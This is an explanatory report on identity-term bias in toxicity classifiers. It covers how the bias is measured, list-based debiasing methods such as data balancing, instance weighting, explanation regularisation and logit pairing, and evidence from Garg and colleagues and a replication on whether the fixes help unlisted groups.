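# Does debiasing a toxicity classifier on a list of identity terms help groups, dialects and platforms outside the list?

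## What is identity-term bias, and how is it measured?

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to be toxic, hateful or abusive. News sites, forums and social platforms use these scores to delete or hide comments, or to decide which ones a human moderator should look at first. The scores are systematically wrong for some comments that name a social group. For example, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely, although the sentences differ by one word and neither is rude.

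Identity terms are words and phrases that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf". Identity-term bias refers to the errors a classifier makes because a text contains one of these terms, especially flagging harmless text as toxic. In *SS-BERT*, Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021) trained classifiers built on the language model BERT on four collections of online comments and read through the mistakes. The false alarms included "men and women are segregated in mosques" and a message from someone who said he was a gay man and happy to chat.

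Identity-term bias persists despite considerable work to reduce it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Words such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" were among the largest contributors to false alarms. When the auditors replaced majority-group terms with minority-group terms and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score on every service.

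Perspective API, Jigsaw's service, comes up often in this report because Jigsaw's researchers did much of the early work on the bias and many later studies use Perspective as a benchmark. *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), reports that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw retrained it without letting users pin a version, so scores from different years are not strictly comparable. Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Most controlled experiments on correcting the bias date from 2018 to 2022 and used networks far smaller than the language models of 2026.

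### Where the bias comes from

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the bias to some identity terms appearing disproportionately often in toxic comments. Their training data was 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Human raters had labelled each comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably drive someone out of the discussion, and non-toxic otherwise. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The figures were 0.8% and 0.2% for "homosexual", and 0.3% and 0.06% for "queer". They were much closer for "white", at 0.9% and 0.7%, and "atheist" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than overall.

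In Dixon and colleagues' test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, those percentages mean that nearly six in ten training comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about one in eight containing "white". Training adjusts a classifier to make its scores match the labels as closely as possible. With data like these, adding a large amount to the score whenever "gay" appears is an easy way to improve the match.

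Such a feature is usually called a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. Mentioning gay people is not rude, but the word often appeared alongside insults on Wikipedia talk pages, as it does elsewhere. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) gathered 1.8 million comments from online forums and found that 8% of all the comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that referred to homosexuality. They write that an unconstrained learning system will often pick up the simplest associations that predict the labels. The networks in the Wikipedia experiment could in principle have used the surrounding words, but Dixon and colleagues argue that the data held too few harmless uses of the terms for training to penalise the shortcut.

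In some comments, though, the correct label depends on the identity term, so Zhao and colleagues object to repairs that only reduce a model's attention to these terms. A good repair has to remove only the unjustified part of a term's effect on the score, which is harder than removing the whole effect.

### The first repair, and the list behind it

Dixon and colleagues listed 51 common identity terms by hand and checked the balance of toxic and non-toxic comments for each. For the terms with the worst imbalance, they added non-toxic text containing the term until the ratio of toxic to non-toxic matched that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for each band of comment length, because toxic comments tend to be short and their models were sensitive to length. The 4,620 added samples came from Wikipedia articles, which the team assumed were not toxic. When people labelled 1,000 of the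 samples, they rated 99.5% as non-toxic.

This was an early case of debiasing, meaning any change to data or training that aims to reduce such errors. For comparison, the team trained a baseline model without the additions, and a control with 4,620 randomly chosen article samples to test whether extra text of any kind would reduce the errors. All the models were convolutional neural networks, a small and now dated design, and the team trained each version ten times.

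They also built a template test set to isolate the effect of the identity term. It consists of artificial sentences made by putting identity terms into fixed frames. "I am ___" and "___ people are just like everyone else" are non-toxic whichever term fills the gap, and "I hate all ___" is toxic whichever term fills it. Fifty terms in these and similar frames gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because the frame determines the label, if a classifier does better on one term than on another, the difference comes from the terms themselves.

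These are the fifty terms:

| Kind of group | Terms in the template test set |
|---|---|
| Gender and sexual orientation | female, male, nonbinary, trans, transgender, gay, lesbian, bisexual, homosexual, queer, lgbt, lgbtq, straight, heterosexual |
| Race, ethnicity and origin | black, white, african, african american, american, asian, canadian, chinese, european, hispanic, indian, japanese, latina, latino, latinx, mexican, middle eastern |
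| Religion | buddhist, catholic, christian, jewish, muslim, protestant, sikh, taoist |
| Age | teenage, millennial, young, younger, middle aged, old, older, elderly |
| Disability | blind, deaf, paralyzed |

The table includes Taoists but has no entry for Hindus, atheists, Arabs, Roma, Native Americans, immigrants, refugees or people with a mental illness. By comparison, *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022) introduced HolisticBias, a collection of nearly 600 descriptors on 13 demographic axes. Dixon and colleagues called their narrow selection a first step and hoped that later work could do without hand-picked terms, but the fifty terms became a standard. Garg and colleagues reused them a year later, and the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues took some of its test sentences from the same templates.

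### Measuring the bias

The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic texts that the classifier flags as toxic. Suppose 200 harmless comments mention "gay" and the classifier flags 40 of them, while it flags 50 out of 1,000 other harmless comments. The rates are 20% and 5%, and the difference of 15 percentage points is the plainest measure of the bias. For a long list of terms, Dixon and colleagues add up the distances between each term's rate and the rate for the whole test set:

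false positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

where FPR is the overall false positive rate and FPRₜ the rate for sentences containing term t. Take three terms with rates of 30%, 10% and 2%, and equally many sentences for each. The overall rate is 14%, the distances are 16, 4 and 12 points, and the sum is 0.32. Identical rates would give zero.

On this measure, the debiased model scored 52.94, 29% below the baseline's 74.13. The control with random text scored 77.72, so random text does not account for the fall. The published totals presumably run over all ten trainings of each model, since a sum of fifty distances cannot exceed 50. On that reading, the average term was about 15 points from the overall rate before debiasing and about 11 points after. Debiasing clearly reduced the unevenness but left most of it in place. The matching sum for toxic sentences that the classifier missed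 also fell, from 36.73 to 30.73, although the team had added only harmless text.

False positive rates depend on a threshold, the score above which a text counts as flagged, and different sites choose different thresholds. Two other families of measures avoid this problem by using the scores directly.

The counterfactual gap, from Garg and colleagues, starts from an identity swap: a copy of a text with one identity term replaced by another and the label kept. For a text x, with f(x) as the classifier's score and Φ(x) as the set of its swaps,

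gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x)

and the gap for a dataset is the average over all texts that contain an identity term. Their baseline classifier gives a worked example. It scored "Some people are ___" at 0.98 for "gay", 0.46 for "Muslim", 0.28 for "Jewish", 0.04 for "Christian" and 0.02 for "straight". Starting from the "gay" sentence, the four differences are 0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96, so the gap is 0.78. Over short harmless comments from a real forum, with 35 terms to swap, the same classifier averaged 0.14.

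Some swaps should change the score. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in "That's so gay", for example, removes a familiar insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric, and because they expect more of them among toxic comments, they focus on the gap for non-toxic ones. A classifier can also have a small gap and still be wrong. One of their repaired versions replaced every listed term with the same placeholder, which made the gap on those terms exactly zero. That version scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged both.

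The remaining measures build on the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 1.0 means that every toxic text scores above every non-toxic one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The debiasing by Dixon and colleagues barely changed the AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments (0.960 before, 0.959 after).

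A classifier with a high overall AUC can still perform poorly on texts that mention one group, so Borkan and colleagues split the test data into texts that mention the group (the subgroup) and all other texts (the background). They then calculate the AUC for different pairings of toxic and harmless texts from the two sets. In a made-up example with eight comments, two toxic background comments score 0.70 and 0.90, and two harmless ones score 0.10 and 0.20. In the subgroup, two toxic comments score 0.85 and 0.95, and two harmless ones score 0.60 and 0.80.

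| Measure | Toxic texts | Non-toxic texts | Value in the example | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | mention the group | mention the group | 4 of 4 pairs in order: 1.0 | The classifier cannot tell toxic from harmless within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | do not mention it | mention it | 3 of 4 pairs in order: 0.75 | Harmless texts about the group outscore toxic texts about other things |
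| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | mention it | do not mention it | 4 of 4 pairs in order: 1.0 | Toxic texts about the group score below harmless texts about other things |

"Positive" here means toxic. The only pair out of order is the harmless comment scored 0.80 and the toxic comment scored 0.70. This kind of mistake leads to false alarms, so BPSN AUC is the most relevant metric for identity-term bias.

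Perspective showed the same pattern. Borkan and colleagues ran its original toxicity model on the template sentences and, for "homosexual", got a subgroup AUC of 0.98, a BNSP AUC of 1.0, and a BPSN AUC of 0.43. The BPSN figure means that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" outscored a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. In a later version, which Jigsaw had debiased with the method of Dixon and colleagues, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

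These AUCs change only when scores shift enough to alter the order of toxic and harmless texts. Perspective also gave higher scores to harmless sentences with "queer" or "black", but not high enough to overtake toxic ones, so the BPSN values for those terms stayed close to 1.0. A site with a low threshold could still flag those sentences. Averaging can also hide a low AUC for a single term. Papers often report each AUC averaged over all identity terms, as *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) does. If nine terms have an AUC of 0.98 and one has 0.60, the average is still 0.94.

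Template sentences also make a classifier look less biased than it is on real comments. Borkan and colleagues had human raters label 450,000 of their forum comments with the groups each one referred to. These labels capture phrases like "same-sex marriage" that a short word list would miss. Both versions of Perspective showed more bias on these comments than on the templates.

### What it would mean for a repair to transfer

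Everything so far concerns terms on the debiasing list ("listed terms") in text much like the training data. Whether debiasing also helps groups, dialects and platforms outside the list is a separate question for each, and a yes for one does not imply a yes for the others.

Transfer to unlisted terms means that debiasing on "gay" and "Muslim" also lowers false alarms for "Hindu" or "Roma", or for other words that name a group already on the list. The headline figure from Dixon and colleagues doesn't show whether this happens, because it combines terms that received extra text with terms that did not. Borkan and colleagues provide some evidence that transfer may fail, since the groups for which the classifier did not improve on short comments, such as black and Asian people, were ones for which Jigsaw had added no harmless text. A proper test holds some terms out of the debiasing and checks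 them afterwards. Garg and colleagues did this by randomly splitting the single-word terms into 35 for training and 12 for testing.

Transfer to dialects is a separate question, because text in a dialect need not mention any group. African American English, a variety of English common among African Americans, has its own grammar and vocabulary, and a classifier can learn those features as shortcuts just as it learns "gay". Dialect bias means a higher false positive rate on text written in a dialect. Hartmann and colleagues list African American English among the kinds of text that Perspective flags disproportionately. In the 2025 audit, two of the researchers sorted a sample of false alarms by cause. Neutral sentences in which only the identity term explained the flag made up between 6% and 27% of the sample, depending on the service, and dialect made up between 1% and 7%. Debiasing on a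 list of group names does not directly address the dialect cases.

Researchers check whether the gain transfers to other datasets through cross-dataset evaluation, which means testing a model on data from a source other than the one it was trained on. Even a single classifier's results often vary widely between datasets. In the audit, Perspective's false positive rate was 1.2% on ToxiGen, a set of partly machine-written statements with few slurs, and 42.3% on HateXplain, a set of short posts by real people. Part of that difference probably comes from the labels, because HateXplain marks hate speech while Perspective scores toxicity. "Loser" and "coward" were among the words behind Perspective's false positives on HateXplain, so some of the flagged posts may have been rude without being hateful.

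Even a change in text length can weaken the effect of debiasing. To debias Perspective, Jigsaw added mostly short comments, where the imbalance was worst. Borkan and colleagues found that the debiased version outperformed the original for most groups on forum comments under 100 characters, but that there was much less change on comments of all lengths.

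## How do list-based fixes work, and what in them could carry over to an unlisted word?

Neural toxicity classifiers store each word as a vector, a row of numbers adjusted in training. The rest of the network combines the vectors of a comment into one raw score, the logit. A sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the logit to a number between 0 and 1, so that 0 becomes 0.50 and −3 becomes 0.05. "Gay" can raise the score through its own vector or through the weights that the network applies to every word. If debiasing changes only the vector of "gay", an unlisted word keeps its old score. If it changes the shared weights, the scores of words with similar vectors change too. BERT-type models mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours, which makes this distinction less sharp but doesn't remove it.

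Training adjusts the classifier's vectors and weights to reduce the loss J(f(x), y), which measures how badly the score f(x) fits the label y of a text x. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct label. A harmless comment has a loss of 3.9 if it is scored at 0.98, but only 0.02 if it is scored at 0.02. List-based methods alter the text, the training comments or this loss.

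### Blindness

The simplest method, which Garg and colleagues call blindness, replaces every listed term with the same token, IDENTITY, before the text reaches the network, both in training and in use. The input then shows that a comment names a group, but not which one. The loss function is unchanged.

IDENTITY takes on the average toxicity of the terms it replaces. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, counted toxic comments for several terms in the Wikipedia data of Dixon and colleagues:

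| Term | Share toxic | Comments containing it |
|---|---|---|
| black | 13.1% | 1,123 |
| gay | 57.4% | 868 |
| blind | 14.8% | 257 |
| homosexual | 34.4% | 202 |
| Mexican | 21.6% | 116 |
| all comments | 9.6% | 159,686 |

If one token replaced only these five words, about 30% of the comments containing it would be toxic. That would be better than before for "gay" but worse for "black".

An unlisted word keeps its own vector and its own history of toxic and harmless comments, so there is no reason to expect blindness to reduce false alarms for it. Even listed groups are only partly hidden. Garg and colleagues point out that changing "Christians go to church" to "Jews go to temple" takes two substitutions. If the list contains only "Jews", the network can still identify the group from "temple".

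### Adding identity swaps to the training data

Augmentation leaves the original comments alone and adds identity swaps of them. From "My gay neighbour fixed my bike", labelled non-toxic, it makes "My Buddhist neighbour fixed my bike" with the same label. Toxic comments get the same treatment. The loss is the ordinary one over a larger set:

Σ J(f(x), y) + Σ J(f(x′), y)

where x′ runs over the added swaps and y is the label of the original.

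With enough swaps, every listed term appears in the same contexts with the same labels, so the network can no longer use the particular term in a comment to predict its label. It can still use the presence of any listed term. Full swapping among the five words in the table would make about 30% of the comments containing each word toxic, still three times the overall rate. By contrast, the harmless articles that Dixon and colleagues added lower the toxic rate among texts containing listed terms.

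The ordinary loss also doesn't directly penalize a difference in score between a comment and the same comment with its identity term swapped. In tests by Garg and colleagues, augmentation reduced the average counterfactual gap on listed terms only from 0.140 to 0.127 for short harmless forum comments. On harmless template sentences the gap rose from 0.180 to 0.226, and "Some people are gay" still received a toxicity score of 0.82.

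Zhang and colleagues object that swapping relies on two doubtful assumptions: that the rest of a sentence is equally likely whichever group the sentence names, and that the label depends only on the rest. The first can fail, for example, when replacing "she" with "he" produces "He gives birth".

Nothing here changes the label counts of an unlisted word. But the network gets more examples in which the surrounding words decide the label. It might learn to rely on them more in general, though the loss doesn't require that.

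A language model can also bring new words into the training data. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, used one to rewrite 2,649 Dutch posts and let it choose the replacements. It used group terms missing from their list of 85, and sometimes turned typically Dutch names into Arabic-sounding ones. It also replaced the colours of a football club with levels of education. This amounts to debiasing on a longer, messier list, and it doesn't help words that the language model never uses.

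### Instance weighting

Zhang and colleagues wanted the effect of a balanced dataset without collecting or inventing text. They treat the training data as a skewed sample from a fair collection of comments, in which toxicity is equally common whichever identity term a comment contains. Each training comment gets a weight

w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

where z is the identity term, P(y | z) is the share of comments with that term that have label y in the actual data, and Q(y) is the share with label y in the fair collection. Training then minimises Σ w · J(f(x), y). Zhang and colleagues set Q(y) to the overall share in the actual data.

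For "gay", a toxic comment gets a weight of 0.096/0.574 = 0.17 and a harmless one gets 0.904/0.426 = 2.12. The roughly 498 toxic comments then count as 83, and the 370 harmless ones as 785. The total is still 868, but only 9.6% of it is now toxic. For "black", the weights are 0.73 and 1.04, so the balance changes little.

The procedure first uses a simple classifier to estimate P(y | z) by cross-prediction, in which the classifier predicts each part of the data after training on the other parts. It then computes the weights and trains the toxicity classifier with them. For the Wikipedia comments, z also included comment length, as in the balancing by Dixon and colleagues.

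The mathematical justification assumes that a comment's chance of entering the dataset depends only on its label and its identity term, and that the selection doesn't change how often each term occurs. It then follows from Bayes' theorem that

w = Q(selected) / Q(selected | y, z)

so comments of a kind that the dataset under-represents count for more, in exact proportion. The average weighted loss on the skewed data equals the average ordinary loss on the fair collection.

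The weak point is the assumption about selection, which implies that the 370 harmless comments with "gay" are a fair sample of all such comments. If most of them are about Wikipedia policy, doubling their weight doesn't train the network on how people talk about their own lives. Still, the method did slightly better than adding harmless articles. The false positive equality difference on the template test set was 7.41 without debiasing, 5.29 with the extra articles and 4.80 with the weights. (These are the totals from Dixon and colleagues divided by ten, which supports the reading that the original totals covered ten training runs.) The AUC on ordinary comments fell from 0.960 to 0.956.

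A comment with only an unlisted term has no entry in z, so its weight stays close to 1 and the imbalance for that term remains. But if a harmless comment mentions "gay and asexual people" and only "gay" is on the list, the whole comment counts about double, which also helps "asexual". Weighting can therefore help unlisted words that often appear in the same comments as listed ones, which is more plausible for "asexual" than for "Roma".

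### Explanation regularisation

Explanation regularisation intervenes in the loss. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, started from a BERT classifier that flagged both a racist post about black people and a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa. They added a penalty on the importance of listed words:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

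L′ is the ordinary classification loss, the sum runs over the listed words in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The importance φ(w) is the change in the raw score when a blank takes the place of the word:

φ(w) = s(x) − s(x without w)

If a sentence has a raw score of 0 with "gay" and −3 without it, then φ is 3, and with α = 0.1 the penalty is 0.9.

This plain version, called occlusion, also penalises what a word contributes in combination with its neighbours, as "blacks" does in "blacks will always be backward". The alternative, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), uses a language model to fill in different neighbouring words and averages φ over the results to estimate how much the word contributes regardless of its context. When the penalty applies to this average, the classifier can still use hateful combinations of words.

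Kennedy and colleagues picked 25 terms from the words that a simple linear classifier weighted most heavily on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They trained BERT on 24,353 Gab posts labelled hateful or not. To measure false alarms, they took 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the 25 terms and assumed none was hateful. The table gives averages over ten runs. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts the classifier flags.

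| Method | F1 on Gab posts | News articles not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Deleting the listed words | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 90.1% |

The figures for news articles varied by about 3 to 5 points between runs, so the three methods near 90% are effectively tied. The strong SOC penalty removes about as many false alarms as deletion and loses less accuracy on hate speech. Plain occlusion has little advantage over deletion. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) later used the occlusion version with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and F1 on the Gab data fell from 49.6 to 43.4.

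All the news articles contained listed terms, so the table cannot show an effect on other words. The penalty applies only to listed words, and whether its effect spreads depends on how the network reduces φ. Kennedy and colleagues ranked words by importance before and after training with the penalty. The related but unlisted words "mosques" and "muhammad" dropped by 260 and 635 places. That may be a sign of transfer, but I wouldn't rely on it, since the unrelated word "nitrous" dropped by 597. A word can also lose rank simply because others, such as "infection" and "poisoned", moved up.

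### Logit pairing

Garg and colleagues took logit pairing from research on making image classifiers robust to small changes in their input. It adds the difference between a text and its identity swap to the loss:

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g is the raw score before the sigmoid, x′ is a randomly chosen swapped version of x, and λ sets the weight of the difference. To save computation, each text gets only one swapped version at a time. If the text contains several identity terms, each one gets a random replacement.

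Their baseline scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. The raw scores are 3.9 and −3.9, which differ by 7.8. With λ = 1, the pair adds 7.8 to the loss, twice the 3.9 that the "gay" sentence already adds because it is misclassified. With λ = 0.05, the pair adds only 0.39. The gap on listed terms in short harmless comments also shrank more as λ increased, falling from 0.140 to 0.071 with λ = 0.05, to 0.007 with λ = 1 and to 0.002 with λ = 5.

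The penalty only controls the difference between the two scores, and the classification loss determines their level. With λ = 5, both sentences scored 0.14, which is a big improvement for "gay" but an increase from 0.02 for "straight".

A tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, shows a variant that deletes the listed terms instead of swapping them. It penalises the squared difference between the classifier's outputs for "I am a gay man" and "I am a man". This removes the term's whole contribution, whereas with swaps all the listed terms could end up with the same raised score. The tutorial's example uses 50 mostly gendered words. Before training with the penalty, deleting them changed the classifier's decision for about 13% of comments about women and 14% of comments about men. Training with the penalty cut both figures by about 90%. However, *Flexible text generation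 for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) found that deletion often damages the sentence. Deletion works best when the term is an adjective, as in "the Muslim woman".

### One penalty, two solutions

What logit pairing does for an unlisted word depends on how the network meets the penalty. A tiny made-up classifier shows why. It reads one word, whose vector e has two numbers, and computes the raw score

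−3 + u · e

where u = (3, 2) holds the shared weights. "Gay" has the vector (1, 0), "straight" has (0, 0) and "Sikh" has (0.5, 0.25). The debiasing list contains "gay" and "straight" but not "Sikh". The raw scores are 0 for "gay", −3 for "straight" and −3 + 1.5 + 0.5 = −1 for "Sikh", which become 0.50, 0.05 and 0.27 after the sigmoid. The pairing penalty is λ times 3.

Training can bring the penalty to zero by changing the shared weights to (0, 2). The first number in the vectors then has no effect, so the score for "gay" drops to 0.05. The score for "Sikh" also drops, to 0.08, because part of it came from the same number.

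Training can also leave the shared weights unchanged and move the vector of "gay" to (0, 0), where "straight" already is. The score for "gay" again drops to 0.05 and the penalty to zero, but the score for "Sikh" stays at 0.27.

| Word | Vector at the start | Score at the start | After changing the shared weights | After moving the vector of "gay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
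| straight | (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sikh (unlisted) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| an insult | (2, 1) | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

The two classifiers are identical on the listed words, so testing on those words cannot distinguish them. The penalty from explanation regularisation also doesn't determine which change occurs, because both reduce the importance of "gay" from 3 to zero.

The last row suggests that training will tend to move the vector of "gay" rather than change the shared weights. The classifier also uses the first number to recognise the insult, whose score falls from 0.99 to 0.27 without it. Changing the shared weights would therefore increase the classification loss, while moving the vector of "gay" has no effect on comments that don't contain the word.

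In this example, gradient descent would also change the word vectors more than the shared weights, because it changes every number in proportion to its effect on the loss. The pairing penalty's gradient has a squared length of 1 for the shared weights and 13 for each of the two word vectors. About 96% of the first small reduction in the penalty (26 parts out of 27) would therefore come from moving "gay" and "straight" towards each other. The exact share depends on the numbers I chose, and real networks have many layers of shared weights. A longer list should help, because every pair of terms affects the shared weights, while only the pairs that contain a word affect its vector. The effects on the shared weights add up if they are in the same direction.

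Designers can also freeze the word vectors during training so that only the shared weights can change. Garg and colleagues let their network adjust both, and the vectors of listed terms ended up close together, which fits with the modest gains they report for held-out terms.

### Swaps that should change the score

Methods that use swaps assume that the copy deserves the same label as the original. That assumption fails for asymmetric swaps, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". If training forces the two scores together, the classifier will either miss the insult or flag the harmless sentence. Slurs create the same problem, so the TensorFlow tutorial warns developers to list only non-pejorative terms.

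Garg and colleagues looked for this kind of damage in their model with λ = 5. Among toxic comments with identity terms, this model missed 83 that the baseline had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric swap. It also caught 20 that the baseline had missed, and none of those had an asymmetric swap.

They also tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where asymmetric swaps should be rarer. This didn't preserve the gap on toxic comments, which still fell from 0.241 to 0.029 with λ = 1. The tiny classifier above shows how this can happen. Once "gay" and "straight" have the same vector, they are interchangeable in every sentence, including those the penalty skipped.

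Another approach is to filter the swaps. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, give the example of a hateful post that calls Muslims terrorists. If "Jew" replaces "Muslim", the stereotype no longer fits and the meaning changes. They use GPT-2, an early language model, to detect such cases. GPT-2 estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, and adding the logarithms gives the log-likelihood of the sentence:

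log P(x) = Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A swap x′ counts as symmetric only if GPT-2 assigns it at least as high a probability as the original, P(x′) ≥ P(x). The method then applies logit pairing to the symmetric swaps. By design, it uses the stereotypes that GPT-2 learned from its training text.

Of about two million Gab posts that each named one group, 2.9% had the original term as the most likely of all the candidates. No swap passes the filter for those posts, so they add no penalty. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, hid the group term in 500 such posts and asked three annotators, all from the research team, to guess it from four options. They were right 75% of the time, so the target can usually be inferred from the rest of the post. The annotators also saw 250 other posts with two possible swaps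 each and chose the one that better preserved the hateful meaning. Their choices matched GPT-2's in 63% of cases, only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and the filter has to make this kind of decision throughout training.

Likelihood also depends on factors unrelated to toxicity. "Gay couples can now marry" is probably a more likely sentence than "Straight couples can now marry", so the filter would discard that swap, even though both sentences are harmless and should get the same score. Rare words lower the likelihood of almost any sentence, so the filter will often discard swaps that introduce a small group. The groups with the fewest training comments may then get the least debiasing, even when they are on the list.

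The classifier trained with the filter nevertheless did well on the 2021 tests. On the Gab data, the difference in raw scores between template sentences fell from 1.99 to 0.87, while F1 stayed at 73.3. Pairing only on non-hateful posts, as Garg and colleagues had proposed, left the difference at 1.98 and lowered F1 to 70.0.

It is less clear that the filter preserves the differences it should. The 2020 paper tested this with stereotyped sentences, for which the researchers expected swaps to keep a large gap. The gap fell from 0.50 to 0.04, which they attributed partly to stereotypes not always being hateful. On similar sentences in the 2021 paper, the difference in raw scores fell from 2.22 to 0.75, but by then the researchers were aiming for a low value.

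Bauer and colleagues tried the same filter on Dutch, but added the surviving swaps to the training data instead of using logit pairing. The filter let through many strange sentences. "Coming out as female" became "coming out as young", and some swaps put adjectives where Dutch grammar needs a noun. The gap on harmless template sentences fell from 0.36 to 0.001, but on toxic ones it rose from 0.11 to 0.20. Asymmetric swaps can't explain the rise, because those templates are toxic whichever group they mention. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the unrealistic swaps added noise, but they didn't test this.

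## Does the fix help groups that are not on the list?

In the most direct test, the fix helped unlisted groups only a little. Garg and colleagues put 35 of the template terms on the debiasing list and held out 12 others. The held-out terms stayed in the training comments, with whatever mix of toxic and harmless uses they had there, so the network could still learn shortcuts from them. After training each version ten times, the team measured the counterfactual gap on short non-toxic forum comments, separately for the listed and held-out terms. The held-out measurement also included the three two-word terms, such as "middle eastern".

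Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues at Carleton College later repeated the experiment in *Replication of “Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness”*. The original forum comments are private, so they tested on Civil Comments, the public collection that Borkan and colleagues assembled. The table gives the gaps from both experiments (lower is better).

| Method | Original, listed terms | Original, held-out terms | Replication, listed terms | Replication, held-out terms |
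|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.064 | 0.175 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.179 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.024 | 0.126 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.034 | 0.141 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.038 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing on non-toxic text only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.035 |

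In the original experiment, the strongest pairing cut the gap by 99% for listed terms and by 16% for held-out terms. Blindness did not reduce the gap for held-out terms, and pairing on non-toxic text alone made it slightly larger than it was with no debiasing.

The paper gives averages without a measure of spread, so it is hard to tell which small differences are real. As λ rises, the gap on listed terms shrinks steadily, but the gap on held-out terms rises from 0.078 to 0.084 and then drops to 0.076. This variation suggests that differences below about 0.01 are noise. The fall from 0.091 to 0.076 may well be real, but the 0.004 gain from augmentation and the 0.004 loss from non-toxic pairing probably aren't. On toxic comments, the strongest pairing reduced the held-out gap by a similarly modest amount, from 0.071 to 0.051.

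Garg and colleagues print example scores for only one held-out term, "Christian". "Some people are Christian" scored 0.04 without debiasing. With the strongest pairing it scored 0.14, the same as the versions with the listed words "gay" and "Muslim". This is a kind of transfer, but it raised the toxicity score of a harmless sentence. Because "Christian" had no false alarms to remove, the example is little evidence of how debiasing affects an unlisted word that starts with a high score.

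### What the replication changes

In the replication, blindness again did not carry over to unlisted groups, but the other methods did far better than in the original. Augmentation reduced the held-out gap by 28%, compared with 4% in the original. Pairing on non-toxic text halved the gap, after slightly widening it in the original. The strongest pairing cut it by 80%.

That last figure isn't a success. Zeng and colleagues point out that the model reached its small gap trivially, by predicting that most comments were non-toxic. It gave "Some people are ___" a score between 0.060 and 0.065 whether the missing word was "gay", "straight", "Jewish", "Muslim" or "Christian". A site using this classifier would have few false alarms about anyone but would let most of the abuse through.

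The weaker pairings may owe part of their gains to the same effect. Lowering all scores by the same proportion also narrows the gaps between them. If two sentences score 0.90 and 0.10, halving both scores cuts the gap from 0.80 to 0.40, although the first sentence still scores nine times as high as the second. In the replication, the share of toxic comments the classifier caught fell much more steeply as λ increased than in the original experiment, and the team came to doubt whether logit pairing suits datasets in general.

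The augmentation result is more interesting because augmentation has no penalty that rewards uniform scores. Zeng and colleagues reduced the held-out gap to 0.126 by adding all 34 possible swaps of each comment, but only to 0.161 by adding one random swap. This fits the idea that a network relies more on the surrounding words once it has seen the same sentence with many different terms. Garg and colleagues may have achieved so little with augmentation because they added fewer swaps, but they don't specify how many they added. The replication also started from word vectors pretrained on Google News, which may have helped because related words then begin with similar vectors.

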